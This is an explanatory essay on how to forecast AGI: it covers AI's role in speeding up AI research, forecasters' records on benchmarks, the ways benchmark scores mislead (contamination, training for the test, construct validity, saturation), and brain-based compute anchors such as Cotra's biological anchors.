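One possible indicator is the share of a company's AI research that AI carries out. If AI did 25% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to take over half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90% (Amdahl's law). AI also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before fits Newman's fast scenario better than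 the slow one, in which growing difficulty cancels out most of the help from AI.

People might remain the bottleneck if AI can't decide which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI thinks a comprehensive set of benchmarks for AI research would give early warning of runaway growth in capabilities. But it notes that the most consequential research happens inside companies, at a scale that would make a realistic benchmark very expensive. A system might choose small experiments well but still be poor at deciding what a company should work on for the next year.

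### Should forecasters wait for the economy?

The usual objection to judging AI by its real effects is that those effects appear too late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. AI seems to be following this pattern. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI, but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years. They thought it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time grew from a few minutes to about a week.

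There are now signs that AI agents affect hiring. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) measured how closely companies' share prices moved with the total use of AI agents, and compared this with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2% over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and exposure to AI in general had no such effect once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents. Share prices reflect what investors expect, though, so some of these companies may have cut hiring for other reasons that investors also foresaw.

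The reply to the objection is that real work exposes missing abilities that nobody thought to test. Newman adds that slow adoption may be informative too, because if companies have to reorganise before they can use an AI, it is less flexible than a new employee, who can usually fit into the company as it is. This is a fair point about some delays, but not those caused by regulation or by managers who haven't tried the latest models.

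Forecasters can get much of the benefit without the wait by giving an AI real work on a small scale. The Remote Labor Index does this with finished projects. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, which an AI agent owns and operates, dealing with events as they happen. One café proves little about other businesses, but a series of such trials could reveal missing abilities long before they showed up in employment statistics. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect such early warning to be gradual. It draws on over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and reports that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

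## How can benchmark scores mislead a forecaster?

Trials of real work are slow and still rare, so most forecasts of AGI rest on benchmark scores. Forecasters have underestimated how fast scores would rise and overestimated what high scores would mean. These mistakes push a forecast in opposite directions, so someone who makes both might still guess the right date for AGI by luck.

### Forecasts and outcomes

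In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best model at the time got 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost what they had expected for mid-2025.

The whole jump came from one model, Minerva, which Google published on the day the forecasts closed. If they had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic, so one resolved forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Still, the forecasters were wrong to think a score near 50% extremely unlikely, whatever the closing date. A year later the best score was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports having predicted slightly more than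 that, after a year of learning from the first miss.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, including experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events in general. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result AI later achieved on MATH and 7.2% to its result on MMLU, the 57-subject exam. The experts had given 21.4% and 25%. Both groups did worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

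People who follow AI closely have since done better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
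| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were close on two measures, too low on two and too high on one. But they were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

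The forecasts scored in 2026 have mostly been too low again. In a survey between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably already between seven and ten hours, judging from its 50% horizon.

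In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten of her January predictions and judged in August that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, but logistics was only about on track. No AI had come close to organising a wedding, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

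Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted that something would happen within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, is another exception. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive signs of forecasters expecting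 too much. So it would be wrong to move every forecast earlier. The bias toward late forecasts is strongest among people who forecast many subjects and don't specialise in AI.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Under the formula behind Epoch's index, suppose that a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, and that the best model's ability rises by 14 points every year, starting at 122. The scores in four successive years would be

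0.4%, 6%, 50%, 94%

Ability rose by the same amount each year, but nearly all of the improvement in scores came in two of those years. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two scores would predict about 11% for the third year, close to what Steinhardt's forecasters predicted for MATH.

One remedy is to extrapolate the logarithm of the odds, log(score / (1 − score)), which in this example rises by 2.8 every year. This doesn't help when the score is still zero. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do a little, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, so nobody could have extended a trend in those abilities. For tasks that AI can't do yet,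 Erdil prefers to start from the task's difficulty, using the human brain as a guide to the resources it requires.

All-or-nothing marking makes jumps in benchmark scores steeper. On MATH, a long solution earns nothing unless the final answer is right. If a model gets each step right 75% of the time, it will solve 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6% of ten-step problems. At 93% per step, it will solve 48%. The score rises by 42 points, when marking each step would have shown a gain of 18. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with the right answer, while 21% used a measure that gives partial credit.

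The jump is still real. Someone who needs correct answers has little use for a model that gets 6% of them right, and much more use for one that gets 48%. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the jump that something new must have happened inside the model, or from the flat years before it that nothing was happening.

Some accelerations are also real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined, including Epoch's index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Neither of these two measures has the S-shaped curve of a single benchmark, so the arithmetic above can't explain their acceleration. Epoch AI got the best fit by giving reasoning models their own trend, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast.

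### High scores that meant less than expected

Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* that people keep "moving the goalposts" for AI because we don't know which abilities a problem requires until a machine solves it. For most of the twentieth century, everyone who could play chess well could also hold a conversation and plan a holiday, so people naturally treated chess as a sign of general intelligence. Then a program that could do nothing else beat the world champion by searching through huge numbers of possible moves and scoring the resulting positions.

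Newman thinks the same happened when GPT-4 did well on a college-level biology exam, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge. The bar exam also favours this combination. Each question comes with all the facts of the case, and a candidate can answer it within minutes, whereas a lawyer has to find out the facts and may work on the same case for years. Nearly all such exams share these features, so passing many of them is less impressive than it looks. Newman compares it to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which wouldn't lead anyone to expect that player to win the Tour de France.

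Racter's 1984 book is a different kind of failure. The program wrote sentences like "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow", and it hadn't found an unexpected way to write well. Any milestone that requires AI to do something only once can be met by a single lucky or odd case.

Forecasters can also read too little into benchmark scores. In 2023 Newman thought AGI was probably decades away, partly because language models only did tasks that a person could finish in a few minutes without revising anything. Within three years, models were completing software tasks that take people about a week. Newman was right that the exams didn't show general intelligence, but models gained the abilities missing from those exams faster than this limitation suggested.

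Even people who build benchmarks have misjudged what scores would mean. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that scored 50% on it to affect the economy much more than such models did. His colleague Greg Burnham replies that models with high scores can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, which is all GPQA tests. Burnham also thinks the wider effects have been large, if you count the money that companies and investors have put into AI.

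Revenue is evidence for Burnham's side. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. People who were roughly right about scores therefore underestimated how much customers would pay. But high revenue doesn't show that AI is close to automating work. The best score on RE-Bench exceeded the level of human experts by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean AI can take over AI research, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and mostly come one at a time.

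Driverless cars show how forecasts can go wrong when they are about real tasks instead of tests. Companies repeatedly promised the cars too early, even though the technology improved enormously. Engineers could discover the next set of problems only after the cars had mastered ordinary roads. These problems included emergency crews, pranksters who put traffic cones on the bonnet, and wet concrete, which one car drove into.

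### Leaked questions

A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. It often happens by accident, since developers collect text from all over the internet and people post test questions there. In the simplest case, where a model gets every leaked question right,

score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true ability

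If a model's true ability on a test is 40%, but 30% of the questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly, it scores 58%. Copies of a popular test spread over time, so later models are likely to have seen more of it, and the resulting rise in scores looks like progress. A constant leak would raise every model's score without creating this false trend.

One way to check for memorisation is to rephrase the questions. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites findings that reasoning models' results can fall by up to 65% after rephrasing. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because rewording also causes errors in models that have never seen the question.

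New questions are a better check. The International Mathematical Olympiad uses six new problems every year, and in July 2026 several AI systems got full marks, 42 out of 42, on problems that weren't public when developers trained the systems. Leaked answers can't explain those scores, so contamination can't be the main reason for AI's progress in mathematics. Contamination is a bigger worry for benchmarks that reuse data from earlier ones, as 43% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did.

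### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score without any leak, by choosing data and training methods that suit the benchmark. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Suppose scores on a benchmark of bug fixes in one programming language normally rise and fall with general programming ability. If a company trains a model heavily on that kind of bug, the model's score will rise much more than its general ability, and the old relationship will no longer hold.

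SWE-bench Verified is close to this example. All its bugs come from Python projects, Anthropic has often put it first when announcing a model, and Epoch AI says some people are employed to raise scores on it. Several forecasters cited this focus on the benchmark as a reason to expect rapid gains in 2025, but their median forecast was seven points too high, so optimising for a test doesn't guarantee success on it.

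The clearest sign that a model was trained for a famous test is a large gap between its score on that test and its score on a newer one aimed at the same ability. Inkling 2 Small's sharp drop in score from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 may be an example. Obscure benchmarks can be more informative than famous ones because AI companies have less reason to train for them. Burnham's team has a set of chess puzzles on which models have made only halting progress, presumably because AI companies don't care much about it. He thinks a general reasoner that can solve extremely hard mathematics should also be able to work through a chess puzzle.

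### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists check this by asking whether the questions cover every important part of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether scores correlate with those on other tests of the same ability but not with those on tests of unrelated abilities.

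Giving a model new tools can easily change what a test measures, even when the questions stay the same. The rules of the MATH benchmark, for example, don't allow people or models to use calculators. Under those rules, the best score in mid-2023 was 69.6%. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%. A commenter under Steinhardt's post argued that this shouldn't count, because in some contests a program can try all thousand possible answers, so the test would measure the ability to write a short script rather than the ability to solve problems.

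Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53% |
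| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". The low figure for statistics matters when comparing two models. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so another model that scores 85% may be no better.

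The review shows that a forecaster usually can't trust a benchmark's name and has to look at the questions. It doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid, since a test can work well even if its creators never checked. Some of the judgments were also difficult. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review ends in 2024, before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which both use real work and human judges.

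### The old reasoning tests are used up

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's suite had nearly reached this point by early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, according to Cotra. A forecaster who watches only a saturated test will think progress has stopped.

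GPQA lasted about two years, a long time for an AI benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks like GPQA are now obsolete. They use only text, a computer can grade them easily, and human experts can do the tasks within several hours and better than AI. Few such tasks remain, so new benchmarks will have to drop at least one of these features.

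The easiest option is to stop limiting the test to text. Epoch's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. In spring 2026 the best models scored about 40%. The task seems to take people well under half an hour.

Longer tasks are another option. Epoch AI suggests having a model play many games of something like *Magic: The Gathering* in a row, to see whether it improves as people do. Very large software projects may also remain useful tests for a while. For the MirrorCode benchmark, Adamczewski asked models to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. He meant it to be very hard, but before its release models could already rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. They had not yet rebuilt his hardest examples, which were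 around 100,000 lines.

Benchmarks could also use work that a computer can't mark. Human marking is expensive, but people already judge one another's work in many fields, and the same judges could mark AI's work. The official judges of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad marked AI's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI would like to see something similar for short-story contests, law reviews and prizes for the best research paper.

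Finally, a benchmark can consist of tasks that no human has yet done. Epoch AI, for example, has collected unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program could check. Because there is no human score to compare against, AI can't complete such a test just by reaching human level, but the test also can't show whether AI has matched people.

All four options cost more than the old kind of test, so Burnham expects scores to arrive more slowly and some evaluations to look more like case studies. Forecasters will have fewer data points to fit a trend to, but each should measure something closer to what they care about.

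### How much does it mean that scores rise together?

The best defence of benchmarks is that their faults differ. One test may have leaked, another may be too narrow, and a third may have errors in its answer key. If models' scores on all of them still rise and fall together, the tests probably measure something real in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this case for mathematics. It argues that a single benchmark would be unreliable, but that statistical models from psychology can estimate mathematical ability from the pattern of scores across the many we have.

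The strong correlations that Epoch's index relies on are good evidence that a model's average over many benchmarks is more informative than its score on any one of them. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because nearly everything about AI has improved at the same time. If two benchmarks measured completely unrelated skills, later models from 2023 to 2026 would still do better than earlier ones on both. The two sets of scores would therefore be strongly correlated, and both would also be correlated with the models' release dates.

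Comparing models released at about the same time would remove most of this effect. If those that are better at mathematics are also better at understanding law, a shared trend over time can't be the reason, though one company may have spent more on everything. The acceleration that Epoch AI found is somewhat stronger evidence than a shared upward trend, since three measures are unlikely to speed up together by accident. But the measures overlap, because all three depend heavily on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They can't show whether judgment or long-term memory improved as well.

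Burnham suggests a more direct test, in which evaluators would keep two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and see whether models improve on both at the same time. He admits that even this could mislead, because a company might happen to buy training data that resembles one of the benchmarks. Adamczewski doubts that generalisation is a single thing. He points out that a model might get much better at learning new video games and still do temp work poorly.

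## Can a model's parameters be compared with the brain's synapses?

Benchmarks can only cover abilities that somebody has thought to test. The human brain offers another basis for comparison, because everyone agrees that it has general intelligence. If we could measure its size in the units we use for AI, we could see how close the largest models are to it.

The usual argument compares parameters with synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another. A human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses. Learning changes how strongly a synapse transmits, so each one seems to store at least one adjustable number, like a parameter. GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters by the best public estimate, so by this argument it is more than 50 times too small to match a person.

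This argument makes two doubtful assumptions: that a synapse and a parameter are comparable units, and that a machine needs as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

### Counting synapses

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates the brain's synapse count from studies of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. These studies suggest that the neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses. It takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if the number is proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. This gives a total of between 180 and 320 trillion.

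Textbooks give 60 to 240 trillion synapses for the cerebral cortex, and less rigorous sources give up to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. One popular figure, 700 trillion, probably comes from multiplying 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 100 billion neurons, even though most of those neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few synapses each.

How much a synapse contributes to a brain's abilities is much less certain than how many synapses the brain has. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI could work like a brain, compares a chess network with a honeybee. The network can probably play better than any human with fewer than 50 million parameters. The honeybee has about a billion synapses, roughly twenty times as many, but cannot play chess. The number of connections a task requires depends on the task and on how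 well the system's design suits it.

### Barak's estimate for a digital worker

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated that a language model would need very roughly 10 to 100 trillion parameters to work as an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He assumed for the sake of argument that enlarging the models of the time would be enough.

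Barak based this estimate only in small part on the brain. He mentioned a figure of 100 trillion parameters for the brain, but called it hand-wavy and saw no reason why artificial networks should have the same ability per parameter. He relied more on what models couldn't yet do. Small error rates add up over a long task, and he expected that removing the last errors would require much larger models. An employee also has to remember what happened last week, while GPT-3 could take in only about three pages of text at once. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, scores mostly rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters brought a similar gain in points.

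Barak then worked out the cost. A larger model needs proportionally more text to make full use of its size, so doubling the parameters doubles the tokens too and quadruples the cost of training. Barak started from GPT-3, which he treated as having 100 billion parameters and costing $5 million to train:

- 10 trillion parameters is 100 times as many, so training costs 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion.
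- 100 trillion parameters is 1,000 times as many, so training costs a million times as much, or $5 trillion.

Running the smaller model would cost $100 to $1,000 per hour of human-equivalent work, and the larger one ten times that. These are 2022 prices, and Barak expected better hardware to lower them. He concluded that generally useful AI was probably achievable but would take more than scale alone.

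That conclusion has held up better than Barak's parameter range. Models have since become more reliable by writing out their reasoning, without extra parameters, so adding parameters was not the only way to remove errors. The range is best read as an estimate of how many parameters would have been needed if scale were the only way to improve.

### From the brain to a date

Two years earlier, Ajeya Cotra had used the brain to forecast when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The main method of Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, has five steps:

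1. **Computation.** The brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Cotra multiplied this by ten, because she judged that the AI designs of 2020 were less efficient than the brain.
2. **Parameters.** Existing networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and a model might have to do this between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with a person. Cotra settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by 30 gives about 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion parameters.
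3. **Training data.** A model with more parameters needs more examples. How long each example lasts depends on the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. For predicting the next word this is about a second, but for some long-term skills it could be years.
4. **Training compute.** This is the number of operations per second, times the seconds per example, times the number of examples.
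5. **Date.** Cotra compared the result with what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half. Spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

The 300 trillion parameters in step 2 fall within AI Impacts' range for synapses, but this is only weak support for the parameter estimate. The two figures aren't independent, because a standard way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses by how often they fire. Cotra's range for the parameter count was also wide, from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion.

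Cotra also considered three other estimates based on biology. The table shows the median compute required under each, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she gave it, as reported in Epoch AI's explanation of the forecast.

| Anchor | Basis | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation by one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 300 trillion parameters, examples of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 65% for all three horizons |
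| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | |
| Genome | one parameter per byte of human DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the last 10% to the possibility that all of these were far too low. Combining everything, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

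All three neural network anchors use the same parameter count, but their results differ by a factor of ten million because they use different horizons. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor shows that a brain's parameters can be counted in more than one way. Human DNA contains about 750 million bytes, 400,000 times fewer than 300 trillion, and evolution selected compact genomes that grow into large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design an equally compact network.

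### How much information does a brain store?

Comparing synapses with parameters one for one treats every synapse as if it held a separate piece of knowledge. Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. (One bit is enough to record the answer to a yes-or-no question.)

Byrnes reached this figure by comparing people with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and held about 100 times as much knowledge as any person about things like grammar, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up one gigabyte. Brain scans and studies of brain injuries suggest that at least 10% or so of the cortex stores it. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is about 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits. To accumulate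 that much, someone would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seemed like rather a lot to Byrnes.

The brain has many synapses for how little it stores, partly because synapses also do the calculating. If a fact has to enter into 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses, whereas a computer can fetch the same stored number repeatedly. In vision, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex each handle a tiny part of the scene, and each apparently has to learn to detect edges separately. An artificial network can use one set of parameters for the whole picture.

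Bits can be converted into parameters. Language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, according to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, so

100 billion bits / 3.6 bits per parameter ≈ 28 billion parameters

That is about 3,600 times fewer than 100 trillion. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, a seventh of Byrnes's total.

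The comparison with GPT-3 is the weakest part of this argument. A commenter objected that it assumes GPT-3 already held all the information needed for human-level language, although working out how much is needed is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes raised the estimate in June 2024 to at most about 100 gigabytes, or a trillion bits, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The same conversion gives 280 billion parameters, still about 360 times fewer than 100 trillion.

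Byrnes also admitted that he had been careless about the difference between stored information and the capacity to store it. A huge network trained on a single word has enormous capacity but almost no knowledge. Spare capacity may be important for learning, though. A brain might keep track of a vast number of tentative ideas about the world, nearly all false, in case the evidence for one builds up. This would explain why developers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If so, 28 billion parameters might be enough to store what an adult knows but too few to learn it.

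Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts based on the brain, objected that a dense network, though compact, uses all its parameters for every word, while a larger and sparser one can activate only the parts it needs. He argued that the brain's size saves energy and lets it learn from far less data, perhaps 100 times less language than GPT-3 needed. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seemed to get about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the cortex does, so the brain's size doesn't seem to be saving computation. That reply depends on a loose definition of "a thought", and it doesn't address Cannell's stronger point, that the brain's size lets it learn from less data.

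A model with 28 billion parameters would not necessarily be as intelligent as a person, even if Byrnes is right about storage. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1. Byrnes thinks people's main advantage over language models is the ability to work out how to do something they don't yet know how to do, which has little to do with how much they have stored.

### Parameters as storage

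Steve Newman, who proposed the list of early signs of AGI, has defended a narrower version of the comparison, suggesting that parameter count is still the right measure of how much a system can store. By that measure, the brain is far ahead of any current model. Describing a synapse takes at least one number, its strength, and may take several more, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. The brain also stores information in its pattern of connections, because it forms and prunes synapses, whereas engineers can describe a language model's layout very briefly.

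There is good evidence that parameters store information in language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers have not disclosed it.

But Newman also asks why language models know so many more facts than people do if brains have so much more room. He suggests that models may learn in a shallower way, which takes up less space but makes the knowledge harder to apply creatively, or that brains may use their synapses inefficiently. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, whereas training adjusts every parameter in a model according to its effect on the final error. Under either explanation, capacity limits how much a system can know but doesn't determine how much it does know or how well it can use that knowledge.

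### Why Cotra's forecast ran late

By 2026, most forecasters thought Cotra's median of 2052 was too late. Scott Alexander revisited her report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that its main error was underestimating the growth of "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The brain comparison was a smaller problem. The forecast implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but the real figure was about 10.7. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of almost 700.

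Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of compute. Most of her error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had expected a yearly improvement of about 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because it seemed harder to optimise for directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 result had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

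A rough calculation shows that the choice of anchor mattered much less. According to Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since mid-2020, matching Grok 3 with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. That is slightly more than the lifetime anchor, and Grok 3 did not transform the world, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low. If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year, developers would reach the short-horizon figure in late 2027, the medium one in early 2031 and the long one in 2034. Estimates of what AGI requires that differ by a factor of ten million would therefore give dates only about seven years apart. The later dates would slip if spending could not keep growing so fast.

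Alexander reports a similar result from a more careful calculation. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI's help with AI research, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave 2030.

### Does this defence concede too much?

Alexander argues that the anchors worked well enough, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the most plausible one gives nearly the same date by itself. But if the anchors hardly affect the date, the comparison with the brain contributes little to the forecast, which depends mostly on how fast effective compute grows, plus an assumption that AGI lies somewhere within a very wide range.

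Averaging the anchors is also hard to justify. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a reasonable attempt to measure the same thing. The evolution anchor assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. It is hard to see how the amount of computation in worms bears on the amount needed to train an AI. If an equally strange estimate at the other extreme happens to cancel this one out, that is no reason to trust the estimates in the middle.

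Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method at the time. He distrusted the anchors and expected new ideas to change how much compute AGI would need in ways that no trend in algorithms would capture. Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate, since Cotra's model didn't include inference-time compute, but Alexander considers this change too small to qualify. That depends partly on how such a shift is defined, but Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late.

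The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what other forecasters now expect, but it isn't a successful prediction yet either. People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so nobody can check how much compute it took. The record does support Cotra's assumption that AI would improve fairly smoothly as effective compute grew.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by contrast, judges the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three compared computers with the brain by operations per second, not by number of synapses. But the 2025 forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much compute AGI requires. They instead extrapolate METR's time horizons, which they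 consider better evidence now that such data exist.

### What the brain can bound

The human brain has a few hundred trillion adjustable connections, so that many are enough for general intelligence. The best possible design would need no more than that and might need fewer, since evolution had no particular reason to find the most compact one. Developers who use a less efficient method may need more, which is why Cotra's range extended so far above the number of synapses.

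The brain doesn't provide a useful lower bound on how many parameters a human-level AI would need. Byrnes's 28 or 280 billion parameters are estimates of the most that a person has learned, and an AI might need fewer, particularly if it can look things up. Byrnes thinks that 16 megabytes, the most memory that a 1982 computer chip could use, would be too little for human-level ability. Those figures are several orders of magnitude apart, and nobody knows where between them the minimum lies.

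A model with 3 trillion parameters therefore isn't 1% of the way to AGI, and reaching 300 trillion wouldn't make a model an AGI. The comparison is more useful as evidence against the claim that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of hardware or electricity, because a brain runs on about 20 watts. Byrnes goes much further and gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. That estimate assumes researchers can find an algorithm about as good as the brain's, and forecasters can't predict when that will happen by counting synapses.

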